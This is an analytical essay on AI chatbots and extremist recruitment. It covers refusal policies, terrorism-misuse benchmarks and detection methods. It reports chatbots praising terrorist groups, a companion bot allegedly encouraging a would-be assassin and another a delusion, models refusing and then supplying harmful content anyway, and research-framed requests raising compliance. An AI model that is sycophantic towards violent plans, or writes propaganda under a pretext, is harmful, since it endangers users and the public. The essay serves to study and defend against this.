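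Juelich told the Washington Examiner that Boko Haram had adopted AI faster, more extensively and more systematically than she expected (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). The region's poor internet access is less of an obstacle to using a chatbot, which takes only a few connected laptops, than to spreading propaganda online, which requires an audience with phones and data.

Her study adds much less on recruitment. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that former fighters said AI had helped with propaganda, but none of the five main findings that HSToday lists concerns propaganda or recruitment. ASIS International mentions AI-assisted recruitment once, as a way to find people with specialist skills, in a passage about how different uses of AI could reinforce each other. This could be something that happened or an illustration,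 but either way it would not show that a chatbot had persuaded anyone to join.

News reports give different dates for Juelich's interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026, and Chow, writing in July 2026, says they took place over the past year. The later dates are probably right. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report, explains that the AI use she studied ran from 2023 through 2024, with one former member able to describe 2025. Small Wars Journal seems to have mistaken that period for the dates of the interviews.

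The former members were describing models that are now two or three years old, and current models are much more capable and have different safeguards. Their accounts also rest on memory and on what they chose to tell a researcher, without records from the AI companies to check them against. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

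Much of the dispute disappears once we distinguish between the uses of AI. Juelich's evidence counts strongly against the belief that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI and use it almost only for propaganda. Her interviews were mostly about people who had already joined, so they don't weaken the sceptics' doubts about automated radicalisation. But she has shown that at least one movement has trained staff, equipment and paid accounts that it could use for recruitment. For now, the sceptics can only point out that nobody has seen automated radicalisation happen. Their case would be much stronger if such a group used AI to write thousands of tailored messages and recruited no faster.

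### Whether a chatbot can take a recruiter's place

A chatbot can easily do some of what the recruiters Berger described did, such as answering questions and keeping people company at all hours. It could also encourage a target to distrust outsiders. But it can't introduce him to a circle of friends unless a group is running it, and it can't travel with him to Syria or vouch for him when he arrives.

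In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, a barrister who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, warned that terrorists might build chatbots to draw people into extremism. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) describes how Hall tested the idea on Character.ai, a service where users create AI characters for others to talk to. One character, whose creator described it as a senior Islamic State commander, praised the group freely and tried to recruit him. Hall then made a temporary chatbot of Osama bin Laden, which also expressed extremist beliefs.

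Hall did not claim that terrorists were already doing this, and the creator of the Islamic State character seems to have made it as satire or provocation. The test showed that a chatbot could play a recruiter, but not that it could recruit anyone. Hall was also an unusual target, since he sought out the character to study it.

Allen tried some far-right characters on the same service. One, modelled on the Italian fascist thinker Julius Evola, recommended an Australian neo-Nazi organisation as a place to start. This is closer to recruitment than praising an ideology is, because it directs the user to real people who could recruit him. There is no evidence that extremists created this character either. Another, whose username was an altered version of the Christchurch attacker's name, gave nonsensical replies, claiming to be a thermal camera from the future and exploding into glitter.

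Allen thinks other crimes are better evidence of the risk from terrorist chatbots than the popularity of sex chatbots, which Hall had treated as a warning. He finds Hall's inference weak because people who want AI romance don't necessarily want AI extremism. Fraudsters and hackers, however, have already built or adapted language models, and a man in Massachusetts made chatbots that impersonated a woman he was stalking. If criminals can do this, a capable terrorist organisation could too.

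Unlike a fraudster's tool, which only has to work for the fraudster, a recruiting chatbot also needs people to talk to it. Allen points out that users would have to seek out such chatbots until someone could create them in large numbers and have them contact people. He adds that platforms and the authorities could take them down. A chatbot with a public address therefore has some of the same problems as an Islamic State video. He concludes that terrorist chatbots are technically possible but were not yet a widespread threat at the end of 2025.

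A human recruiter could also use a language model less conspicuously, by having it draft replies that he sends from his own account. He could then talk to more people, or to people whose language he doesn't speak, and still vouch for them himself. The target would see only an ordinary chat. No published case shows a group doing this, but only the recruiter and perhaps the AI company would know if it happened, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

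### A chatbot that agrees too readily

The best-known case linking a chatbot to political violence involved no recruiter. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he had come with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He said this would avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under British command shot hundreds of Indians. For several weeks he had been talking to "Sarai", a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he regarded as his girlfriend, and he had told it about his plan. He also imagined himself as a villain from *Star Wars* and believed that he and Sarai would reunite after death.

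Allen reports that Sarai allegedly indulged this fantasy. Nobody had built the chatbot to promote political violence, and Chail joined no movement. He may have gotten approval from it, which is one thing people get from radical friends. But a friend might also have been alarmed or told someone. Chail had mental health problems, and one case can't show whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

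AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong, sycophancy. It differs from recruitment in several respects:

| | Chatbot built to recruit | Assistant that agrees too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the user to become an extremist | The person who built it | Nobody |
| Where the extreme ideas come from | Mostly the movement | Mostly the user |
| What it may offer | Arguments, attention and a way to reach the group | Approval and company |
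| Who talks to it | People who find it or whom it contacts | Anyone who already uses a chatbot |
| Evidence by the end of 2025 | Characters of unclear purpose, but no confirmed recruit | One confirmed case, Chail |

The last row follows Allen, who called Chail's the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise himself towards political violence. He also mentioned a French case, then still before the courts, that appeared similar. Hall had earlier described Chail as the only person he knew of who had discussed an attack plan with a chatbot. That was out of date by the time Allen wrote. Allen listed five plots or attacks from 2025 in which people had used AI for planning.

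*The Handler Was the App*, a newsletter by Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, reports that by July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence. But most people who ask for help with an attack presumably already want to carry one out, so we can't infer from this count how many people a chatbot has led towards violence. Chail's case is unusual because his conversations may have affected whether he acted as well as how.

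Ingram also discusses a case that a court has yet to decide. In September 2025 Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, went armed to a site near Miami airport. According to his father's lawsuit, he believed that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious and in love with him, and that he had to intercept a truck carrying its robot body. No truck came, and he died by suicide three days later. His father alleges that Gemini encouraged the delusion and gave him missions. Google responds that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

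If the allegations are true, a chatbot helped to create a dangerous belief with no recruiter, propaganda or existing ideology. The case goes further than Chail's, because Chail drew his stated motive from history. It would still not be recruitment, because there was no movement for Gavalas to join and no out-group that such a movement would have to defeat to succeed. Ingram thinks that in the overwhelming majority of cases people still radicalise through other people.

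The two kinds of chatbot need different safeguards. A developer can tell a model not to write for Islamic State or play one of its recruiters. That instruction would have made no difference to Chail, who needed no recruitment material and, as far as is known, never asked for any. To help someone like him, a companion chatbot would have to stop agreeing when a user describes a plan to kill, even though the rest of the conversation resembles the affectionate role-play that its other users pay for.

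## Refusing requests for recruitment material

AI companies publish two kinds of rules about what their models may write. A usage policy sets out what users may do with the model, and a company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. A model may refuse a request that the usage policy allows, such as a historian's question about Islamic State's leaflets, or fulfil one that plainly breaks the policy, such as a recruiter's request for a leaflet.

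### What the companies forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit people from using their models to support violent extremism, though the relevant clauses don't mention recruitment. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit terrorism and hate-based violence. They separately prohibit manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism, as well as material support for people or organisations associated with it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, adds a rule for the model itself.

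| Document | What it forbids | What it allows for legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Using its services for terrorism or violence | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |
| OpenAI, Model Spec of October 2025 | Content that praises, endorses or aids violent extremist agendas | Critical, discouraging or factual discussion, for example in news, history or education |
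| Anthropic, usage policy | Inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism | No exception in the clause itself |
| Google, usage policy | Content that facilitates violent extremism | Possible exceptions for education, documentary work, science or art, or where the public benefit is much greater than the harm |

Anthropic's clause has no exception, but a teacher who explains how Islamic State recruits doesn't need one, because the teacher isn't promoting the group. Exceptions matter for work that would otherwise fall under the ban, such as a convincing speech for a militant in a novel. Google's policy is the clearest on this, and Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentions journalism. But Google only says that it may make exceptions, so a novelist can't know in advance whether one applies. None of the usage policies lists preventing extremism as grounds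 for an exception, although Google's public-benefit clause could cover it.

The Model Spec is the most specific of these documents. Neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override its rule on extremism. One of its examples is a request for a pamphlet urging young people to join Islamic State. The model should decline, but offer to explain in general terms how such pamphlets work, what the warning signs are and how families and teachers can respond. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model condemns the group but still writes the pamphlet. The model may quote real propaganda to explain why it is harmful, as long as it labels the quotation and adds criticism.

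In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised this document around five values, so the wording on extremism may have changed. The substance probably hasn't changed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar", with the same absolute prohibitions.

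### What tests of refusal have found

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents the first results of the organisation's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which it published in July. The organisation graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models to harmful requests in English. Each request was a single message, and the testers didn't follow up or try again after a refusal.

The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, which OpenAI's pamphlet example rules out. Around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what someone could easily find with a web search. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, although the technical content was the same.

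These averages depend on which models the organisation chose. Most were open-weight, including two that complied with 89% and 100% of requests after third parties had removed their safety controls. If every model received the same number of requests, about 92 each, leaving out these two would raise the rate of full refusals from 57% to about 61%. With so few requests, each model's refusal rate could be wrong by around ten percentage points in either direction. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

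Tech Against Terrorism's announcement of its benchmark results gives refusal rates for explosives, edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and firearms, but none for propaganda or recruitment. The benchmark covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation has identified, and it is unclear from the announcement whether propaganda or recruitment was among the 26. Extrapolating from the weapons results would be unwise because they vary so much. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons.

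The effect of claiming to be a researcher is more likely to carry over to requests for recruitment material, because the claim is more believable there. Many honest people have a reason to ask about propaganda, while a researcher seldom needs working instructions for a weapon.

Every request in the benchmark was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The ranking doesn't show whether a model has good judgement or simply refuses any question about terrorism. A fairer test would pair each harmful request with a legitimate one that looks similar. XSTest, a general benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, does this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A version for extremism could pair a request for a recruiting speech with a request for help analysing one.

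The Attempt to Persuade Eval, published in 2025 by researchers at FAR.AI and several universities, measures whether a model tries to persuade someone. One model plays the persuader, another plays the listener, and a third judges whether the persuader made an attempt. The topics range from harmless ones to joining a terrorist group. Many models, both open-weight and closed, often made an attempt on harmful topics. The benchmark is closer to recruitment than questions about firearms are, but it counts a feeble attempt the same as a convincing one, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

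XGUARD, another benchmark from 2025, partly solves this problem by sorting responses into five levels of danger, from 0 to 4. Its 3,840 prompts are based on real social media posts and news. The scale lets a developer distinguish a model that often makes mildly sympathetic remarks from one that rarely fails but produces a finished piece of propaganda when it does. A refusal rate would make the first model look worse, although the second may be more dangerous.

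*When Agents Persuade* (2026) found that older models wrote propaganda when asked and relied on techniques such as loaded language and appeals to fear. Further training greatly reduced this. But charities and political parties also use these techniques, so a model trained to avoid them could become worse at legitimate persuasion without getting better at recognising a recruiter.

In all these tests, someone asks the model for harmful content or tells it to persuade. A newer benchmark, Elevate, examines how chatbots respond to users who want neither but bring them a grievance. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation has tested 11 chatbots with it. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (Windeler and Rice) describes what appears to be the same benchmark at an earlier stage.

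In one evaluation design, an AI system plays a user who is vulnerable to radicalisation and holds a long conversation with the chatbot. The simulated user might glorify an attack or treat violence as an answer to a political grievance. Judges score the whole conversation against criteria that the designers developed with experts. A panel that includes people who work with those leaving violent extremism checks whether the scenarios are realistic. The designers also compare AI judges' scores with human judges' scores, and treat the experts' scores as the standard.

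Long conversations matter because a chatbot could refuse every request for a leaflet and still spend an hour agreeing with a user's hatred of his neighbours. Windeler and Rice note that safeguards can break down in longer conversations, where sycophancy is also more common. Tests with simulated users can show how a chatbot behaves in such conversations, but not whether a real person would have become more willing to use violence.

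Outside researchers may need the companies' permission for some of this work. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits deliberately bypassing its safeguards without authorisation. Companies have good reason to stop people from presenting attacks as research, but these rules also give them a say in who may test their systems and how.

### Topic, stated purpose and output

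A developer could decide whether to refuse a request based on its topic, the user's stated purpose, or the effect the answer would have if someone posted it. These three tests give different results for six requests a chatbot might receive.

| Request | Topic test | Stated-purpose test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A historian's summary of how Islamic State recruited | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
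| A recruiter's speech for a novel | Refuse | Allow | Depends on the passage |
| Examples to train content moderators | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| A message that argues against joining | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| A translation of a real leaflet | Refuse | Depends on the reason given | Refuse |
| A message fitted to a lonely 16-year-old | Allow if it names no movement | Allow if the purpose sounds kind | Often allow |

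The topic test is the simplest, but it gets most of these cases wrong. A model applying it would refuse to write the historian's summary, which nobody could use to recruit, because the summary mentions Islamic State. It would also refuse to help charities argue against the group. Yet it might write the message to the 16-year-old, since a friendly invitation to a private chat needn't mention a movement.

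The stated-purpose test works well for the historian but depends on his honesty. In the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, claiming to be doing research raised compliance by 25 percentage points. A recruiter can just as easily claim to be a novelist. The model could ask more questions, but a liar would invent a better story. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. When the intent is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should usually assume the best.

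Users' statements about their purpose are more credible when they are incriminating, because people have plenty of reasons to pretend to be researchers but few to pretend to be terrorists. An admission of harmful intent should therefore count strongly towards refusal, while a claim to have a good purpose should count only weakly towards compliance. The Model Spec reflects this difference: a model may calculate the volume of a sphere for someone who mentions a bomb in passing, but should refuse the same calculation for someone who says he wants to build one. Similarly, a model should not correct the spelling on a leaflet for a user who says he is recruiting for Islamic State, even though he could easily check it in a dictionary.

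Under the output test, the model should not write an answer that would work as recruitment material if someone copied it out of the conversation and posted it where potential recruits would see it. Users gain much less by lying under this test, because a recruiter who poses as a historian gets a summary of how Islamic State recruited, and one who poses as a campaigner gets an argument against joining.

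The test also depends less than it seems on the definition of recruitment material, which refers to the material's purpose. A model can't determine what the user intends to do with a text, but it can often identify the effect the text is designed to have on readers. A speech that praises a real movement's attacks and asks people to join is designed to recruit, whoever requested it.

I think the output test is the best of these as a starting point, but it fails in several ways.

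### Where the output test fails

Content moderators need training examples that resemble what extremists post, so the most useful examples would also be the most dangerous if posted on Telegram. A model applying the output test would refuse to write any of them. A developer could make an exception for moderators whose identity and employer it has checked. OpenAI already grants some approved partners case-by-case exceptions, and Anthropic has programmes that adjust safeguards for verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar scheme for moderators and researchers of extremism would let a developer verify a user's purpose instead of relying on what the user says.

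Such a scheme would work best for large organisations. A volunteer who moderates a small forum may find it hard to prove who she is, and some banned groups go to small platforms. Still, moderators often don't need a model to write new propaganda, because they have real posts to learn from. They may need more help with harmless posts that look extremist, such as satire and ordinary religious chants, and a model can write those for anyone.

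The novelist's request is harder to judge because a novel about radicalisation may fail if its recruiter is unconvincing, and a reader may need to feel the speech's appeal to understand why the character follows him. The danger depends mainly on whether the passage would still work as recruitment material outside the book. A conversation in which the listener hesitates and the recruiter misjudges him is specific to the story, but a three-page address to young Muslims in general, with praise for a real group and instructions to contact it, would work just as well without the novel.

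Inventing only the movement's name gives limited protection, because a user could replace it with a real one in seconds. Inventing its grievances, enemies and history as well would help much more, since a real recruiter would then have to rewrite most of the speech. But this wouldn't suit a novelist who wants to write about Islamic State. Under the output test, the model will probably refuse to write some passages that a good novel could have used. I think this loss is acceptable if the model helps with everything around the speech, although a novelist could reasonably disagree.

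The output test conflicts directly with OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 on translation. Under one rule in the Spec, the model should translate, summarise or correct text that the user has supplied, even if the result would ordinarily count as restricted or sensitive content. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the text gains little from a new version, and that many other tools can translate it. This exception doesn't override other kinds of rules, so whether it covers a recruitment leaflet is debatable. A reader could treat the leaflet as sensitive content that the user already has, or treat translating it as aid to an extremist agenda.

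OpenAI bases its reasoning on what the user gains, but a leaflet does harm through its effect on readers. A supporter who can already read an Arabic leaflet may want it translated for people who can't, and this could help Islamic State more than a new leaflet would. The argument about other translation tools is stronger, except for languages they handle badly and requests to improve the style as well as translate.

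Most people who need such a leaflet in their own language, including journalists, police officers and worried parents, don't need a print-ready version. A model could give them a literal, sentence-by-sentence translation with notes on religious terms and false claims. A supporter could still remove the notes and polish the translation, but he would have to do more of the work himself.

The message to the 16-year-old is the hardest case, because the text may be harmless in itself. Suppose a user describes a boy who has lost his friends and asks for a message inviting him to join an online group. A youth worker and a recruiter could send the same message. The output test can't distinguish their requests, because the harm depends on who runs the group.

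A model can still look at how the message treats the boy. A youth worker can say who she is and where she works, and has no reason to object if his parents read the message. A request is much more suspicious if the user wants to conceal the sender's identity or aim, encourage the boy to keep secrets, or turn him against his family. A model should refuse to help with this even if nobody has mentioned an extremist movement, because sexual predators and fraudsters use the same methods. OpenAI prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities and endangering anyone under 18, and Anthropic prohibits abusive practices that exploit people because of their age.

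A careful recruiter would leave out these details and ask only for a warm message to a shy boy. Refusing all such requests would be unreasonable, since most come from relatives, teachers and friends. A single request of this kind gives the model no evidence of recruitment, so only the account's wider activity could reveal the pattern.

The developer therefore needs more than one test. It can use the output test to decide most requests for a finished text. The model should refuse users who say they intend to recruit, even if the text looks harmless, and it may answer a user with a verified job where it would refuse others. For private messages to a particular person, the model should pay most attention to secrecy and manipulation. Tailoring matters less, partly because personal data usually makes a message only slightly more persuasive.

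### The cost of refusing too much

Extremist movements interest far more people than they recruit, so even a small error rate can affect many legitimate users. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a month about such movements, 1,000 of them from people who want to recruit. A model that refuses 90% of the recruiters' requests and 5% of the rest would correctly refuse 900 requests and wrongly refuse 49,950, or about 55 wrong refusals for every correct one. If each wrong refusal took ten minutes of a user's time, users would lose more than 8,000 hours a month.

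Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the 900 refusals achieve. Refusing to write a recruiter another general speech praising Islamic State may prevent hardly any recruitment, since he can reuse an old one. A translation into a neglected language, or replies for dozens of private conversations, could save him much more work. A developer should therefore accept more wrong refusals for those requests than for general propaganda, and almost none for factual questions.

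Mistaken refusals also affect some groups more than others. If a model treats words like "jihad" and "nasheed" as warning signs, it will refuse Muslims who ask about their own religion or want help with a song for a wedding. It will refuse people who work against extremism more often than almost anyone else, because they ask about it so often. A model that refuses to explain a coded phrase to a teacher may leave her unable to tell whether a pupil is in trouble.

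Refusal can do the most damage when the user is thinking of joining an extremist group. He may have a recruiter who answers his questions at any hour, and a chatbot that ends the conversation makes the recruiter's attention more valuable to him. OpenAI tells its models to discourage such a user without lecturing him.

Companies have incentives to underestimate the harm done by needless refusals. A recruitment leaflet written by a well-known chatbot could make headlines, but a teacher whose request is refused will usually just give up. Benchmarks that contain only harmful requests also reward refusal. Some developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic states that being blocked by its real-time safeguards does not in itself mean that a user has broken the rules. OpenAI marks several needless refusals in its examples as violations, including a refusal to write a paragraph criticising "conversion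 therapy" for gay and transgender people.

### Refusal while open-weight models exist

Anyone ChatGPT refuses can use an open-weight model instead, including one whose safeguards have already been removed. The two models in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark with their safeguards removed refused almost nothing. Critics can therefore argue that refusals by OpenAI or Google inconvenience historians without stopping recruiters.

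The objection that extremists can get help elsewhere is stronger for recruitment material than for weapons. Someone building a complicated weapon may need the most capable model available, because a small technical mistake can ruin the result. A leaflet doesn't need to be nearly so exact, and models much older than today's already wrote extremist text that confused specialists. A determined group with a suitable computer can get adequate propaganda whatever the leading companies do.

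Many extremists seem to prefer the well-known chatbots. The Moonshot analysts found people on Telegram splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, and former Boko Haram members described using popular commercial services, although open-weight models already existed. Convenience is probably one reason. About half of the pro-Islamic State outlets that Ayad listed had a single operator, who may lack the skill or patience to set up an open-weight model.

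A weakness of this evidence is that extremists may stay with commercial chatbots partly because those chatbots refuse them too rarely. Stricter refusal could push them towards open-weight models. As with Twitter's removal of Islamic State supporters, refusal could discourage casual supporters while the most dedicated carry on elsewhere. Those who carry on may be more dangerous, and chatbot companies would no longer see what they ask.

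The objection shows that refusal can't keep recruitment material from a capable organisation, but it doesn't show that refusal has no effect on anyone else. Refusal can be useful without stopping every recruiter, though it would probably be too strict if it blocked 55 legitimate requests for every harmful one.

Some of the remaining risk depends on the people who publish and distribute open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism calls for safeguards in how people evaluate and distribute models, but not for a ban on open-weight ones. For instance, download sites could stop hosting models whose makers advertise that they never refuse requests. Copies would still circulate, as banned videos do, but a curious teenager would be less likely to come across one. Developers would also need to find out how often extremists already use open-weight models in order to follow Czerwinsky and Macdonald's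 advice to base safety work on what extremists actually do.

### Partial answers

A model can refuse to write a leaflet without ending the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company changed its models' refusal style in September 2025 to "safe completion", where the models give as much help as they safely can and are open about what they leave out.

A good partial answer can resemble the 15% of benchmark responses that opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, because both include objections as well as help. A developer can tell them apart by deleting the warnings. If a usable leaflet remains, the model has complied, however strong the warnings were.

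For the six requests, partial answers might look like this:

| Request | What the model can provide | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Historian's summary | A full answer, with short labelled quotations | Nothing the historian needs |
| Novelist's recruiter | The scene, the listener's thoughts and fragments of the speech | A complete speech that would recruit outside the novel |
| Moderator's examples | Analysis of real posts, and harmless posts that look suspicious | New propaganda, unless the developer has verified the moderator |
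| Counter-message | The whole message | A long opening in the movement's voice that someone could cut out and use |
| Leaflet translation | A literal version with notes | A polished version ready to publish |
| Message to a 16-year-old | A friendly message from a sender who says who they are | Secrecy, a false identity or attempts to separate him from his family |

Some counter-messages imitate the material they oppose, as the Vienna project's videos did. A written one might open with a page of sincere-sounding praise before the narrator changes his mind, and a supporter could use that page alone. The model should therefore limit the imitation by including the narrator's doubts from early on and throughout.

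Explanations can also be too useful to recruiters. It is reasonable to tell a teacher that recruiters offer belonging and present the world as a struggle between "us" and "them", since these general patterns help people recognise recruitment and OpenAI includes much the same points in its sample reply about the pamphlet. Ranking these appeals by how well they would work on one particular boy is different, because it mostly helps someone who is trying to influence him.

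A user could also ask for the parts of a leaflet separately and put them together himself. If the requests come in one conversation, the model should judge them as a whole. It can't do this if he spreads them over several accounts, although he then has to do much of the writing and planning he wanted to avoid.

The right partial answer depends on who is asking and what they ask for. If a user says he is considering joining Islamic State, OpenAI considers it a violation for the model to describe the stages that recruits typically go through. A potential recruit could use that description as directions, though it would be a good answer for a teacher.

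OpenAI's recommended reply to this user describes the group's crimes and the legal consequences of supporting it, and suggests talking to someone he trusts or to a crisis service. This is safe and accurate, but it reads more like an official notice than a conversation. The user says that the group claims to defend traditions, but the reply doesn't ask which traditions he cares about or who told him this. The model could ask, as a recruiter would, and then point out that the group has killed many Muslims who followed traditions of their own.

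OpenAI's Model Spec has other rules that would help here. Since October 2025, it has discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the model. Under principles added that December for users aged 13 to 17, the model should encourage the involvement of parents and other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. A model that follows these rules would keep talking to the potential recruit while trying to involve a friend or relative, who can still help after the chat ends.

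## Detecting recruitment material and those who ask for it

If a request for a friendly message to a lonely boy doesn't show whether a youth worker or a recruiter wrote it, the AI company could look for evidence in the rest of the conversation or in the account's other requests. If the sender then posts the message on social media, the platform can see who receives it and how they respond.

| Where to look | Who can see it | What may show up there | What it misses |
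|---|---|---|---|
| The single request | The AI company | A named group, an admitted aim, a call to join | Requests that look harmless on their own |
| The whole conversation | The AI company | A leaflet requested in parts, growing approval of violence | Work spread over several conversations |
| The account over time | The AI company | Similar messages to many different targets | People who use several accounts or share one |
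| The platform where the text appears | The platform, its users and sometimes researchers | The audience, the links, accounts that act together | The original request, and many private messages |

The first three rows apply only to a model that runs on the AI company's own computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the company can't see what they ask for or what the model writes, and only the platform has a chance to detect the material.

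### What an AI company can see

Checking a single request is quick and can stop the model before it writes anything. The check works best when the request itself contains evidence, such as an Islamic State leaflet that a user pastes in for translation. Refused requests are also evidence, because a user whom the model refuses ten times in an evening has shown a strong interest in getting recruitment material, even though they received none.

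OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the main reason for looking beyond a single message: it can seem harmless alone, while a pattern within a long conversation or across several conversations suggests something worse. The conversation may also reveal a potential recruit who, like Chail, never asks for recruitment material.

Longer conversations also give a classifier more chances to be wrong. Suppose it checks each message separately and wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a conversation of 50 harmless messages has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. A company therefore needs to judge the conversation as a whole instead of adding up the alarms.

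An account's history can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. One warm message to a shy boy is unremarkable, but forty such messages to boys in different towns, all inviting them to the same private channel, would deserve a closer look. A youth charity might also write forty such messages, so somebody has to find out what the channel is.

OpenAI looks for recruitment material and the people who ask for it using classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists (lists of forbidden items), which flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then review the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer investigation or close the account, and the user can appeal.

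Account histories are less useful when several people share one account. The extremists on Telegram who split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions would leave a history that mixes several people's requests, and so would a Boko Haram unit that typed in questions for its fighters. When a business builds an app on an AI company's model, that business may be the only one that knows which user wrote a message.

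### What a platform can see

Platforms can see what a user does with AI-written material, though not what the user asked the model to write. They can see who follows the account, which links it posts, whether thirty other accounts post the same text, and whether an adult stranger is writing to dozens of teenagers. If extremists find it harder to get material to an audience than to make it, detection can hurt them most when they try to distribute it.

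Outsiders can also study public posts, as Ayad did with those of Islamic State's supporters. Recruitment becomes harder to observe as it gets more serious, because recruiters usually move part of the conversation to private channels. On a service with end-to-end encryption, the operator can't read the messages and depends largely on reports from recipients.

A platform could also try to detect whether a model wrote a post. The OSCE brief reports that AI-made content is spreading much faster than efforts to label it, such as watermarking. Even a perfect label would be of limited use, because millions of harmless posts contain AI-written text and a leaflet written by a person can recruit just as well.

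### How hash-matching works

Platforms have used hash-matching against extremist videos and images for years. It has five steps:

1. A moderator decides that a file, such as an execution video, is extremist.
2. A program converts the file into a hash, a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint.
3. The platform stores the hash and can give it to other companies without sending them the video.
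4. When a user uploads a file, the program calculates that file's hash in the same way.
5. If the new hash matches a stored one, the platform blocks the upload or sends it to a moderator.

The simplest hashes find only exact copies, because changing one pixel produces a completely different hash. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which describe roughly what a picture looks like. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, reduces an image to a coarse pattern of light and dark and records it as 256 binary digits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of those digits, while a resized copy differs from its original in only a few. Facebook suggested treating two pictures as a match if they differ in around 30 digits or fewer.

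A heavily altered image can differ from the original by more than the platform accepts as a match, and so escape detection. The platform could allow larger differences, but it would then start to block unrelated pictures.

A new AI-generated image has no original in a hash database. A cartoon of a notorious Islamic State scene shows the same event as the video, but its pattern of light and dark is new. Companies can fingerprint text too, but a model can word the same appeal differently every time. The best-known shared hash database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) criticises the database for recording pieces of content but not the ways people misuse models, and writes that synthetic media can evade it.

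This weakness of hash-matching matters less for AI-made videos that become popular. The first upload gets through, but once a moderator has added its hash, the platform can find later copies, so hash-matching remains useful against mass propaganda. It is almost useless against private persuasion, because a message tailored to one reader has no later copies.

### Classifiers and what falls below their thresholds

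A classifier can work on material that nobody has seen before. To build one, people label thousands of examples as extremist or not, and a program learns which features go with each label. The classifier then gives each new text a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company chooses the threshold above which it will act. The scores below are invented.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| A post that names Islamic State and calls for an attack | 0.97 |
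| A news report about such an attack | 0.70 |
| A teacher's question about nasheeds | 0.35 |
| A recruiter's friendly invitation to a private group | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags only the first text. To catch the recruiter, the company would have to lower the threshold below 0.04, and the classifier would then also flag the journalist, the teacher and a great many ordinary invitations. The recruiter's invitation scores so low because most people who write friendly invitations are not recruiters. More training would help only if the text of recruiters' invitations differed from the text of other people's.

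Czerwinsky and Macdonald criticise thresholds that depend on names and slogans, and thresholds that cover only a few harms, such as weapons and attack planning. They also object to a single category of "violent extremist content", because movements differ in their language, symbols and style. A classifier trained mainly on neo-Nazi posts would have no basis for giving a high score to a picture of a lion with a nasheed playing, although the combination may be jihadist propaganda.

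Separate classifiers for each movement could do better, though each would have fewer examples to learn from and would go out of date as slang changes. The reasoning models on OpenAI's list of tools may also be better at recognising satire or fiction, because they can work through the context before classifying a text. But they cannot work out from a friendly invitation who runs the group.

### Automated accounts that are too consistent

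A detector could instead measure how consistently an account behaves over many posts, a signal Olejnik (2025) proposes in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*. Olejnik had four small models, all able to run on a good home computer, write as eight invented characters, each with a political position, a style and a tone. The characters replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, which produced 11,520 replies. One of the four models then scored how well each reply, including those it had written, fitted the assigned character.

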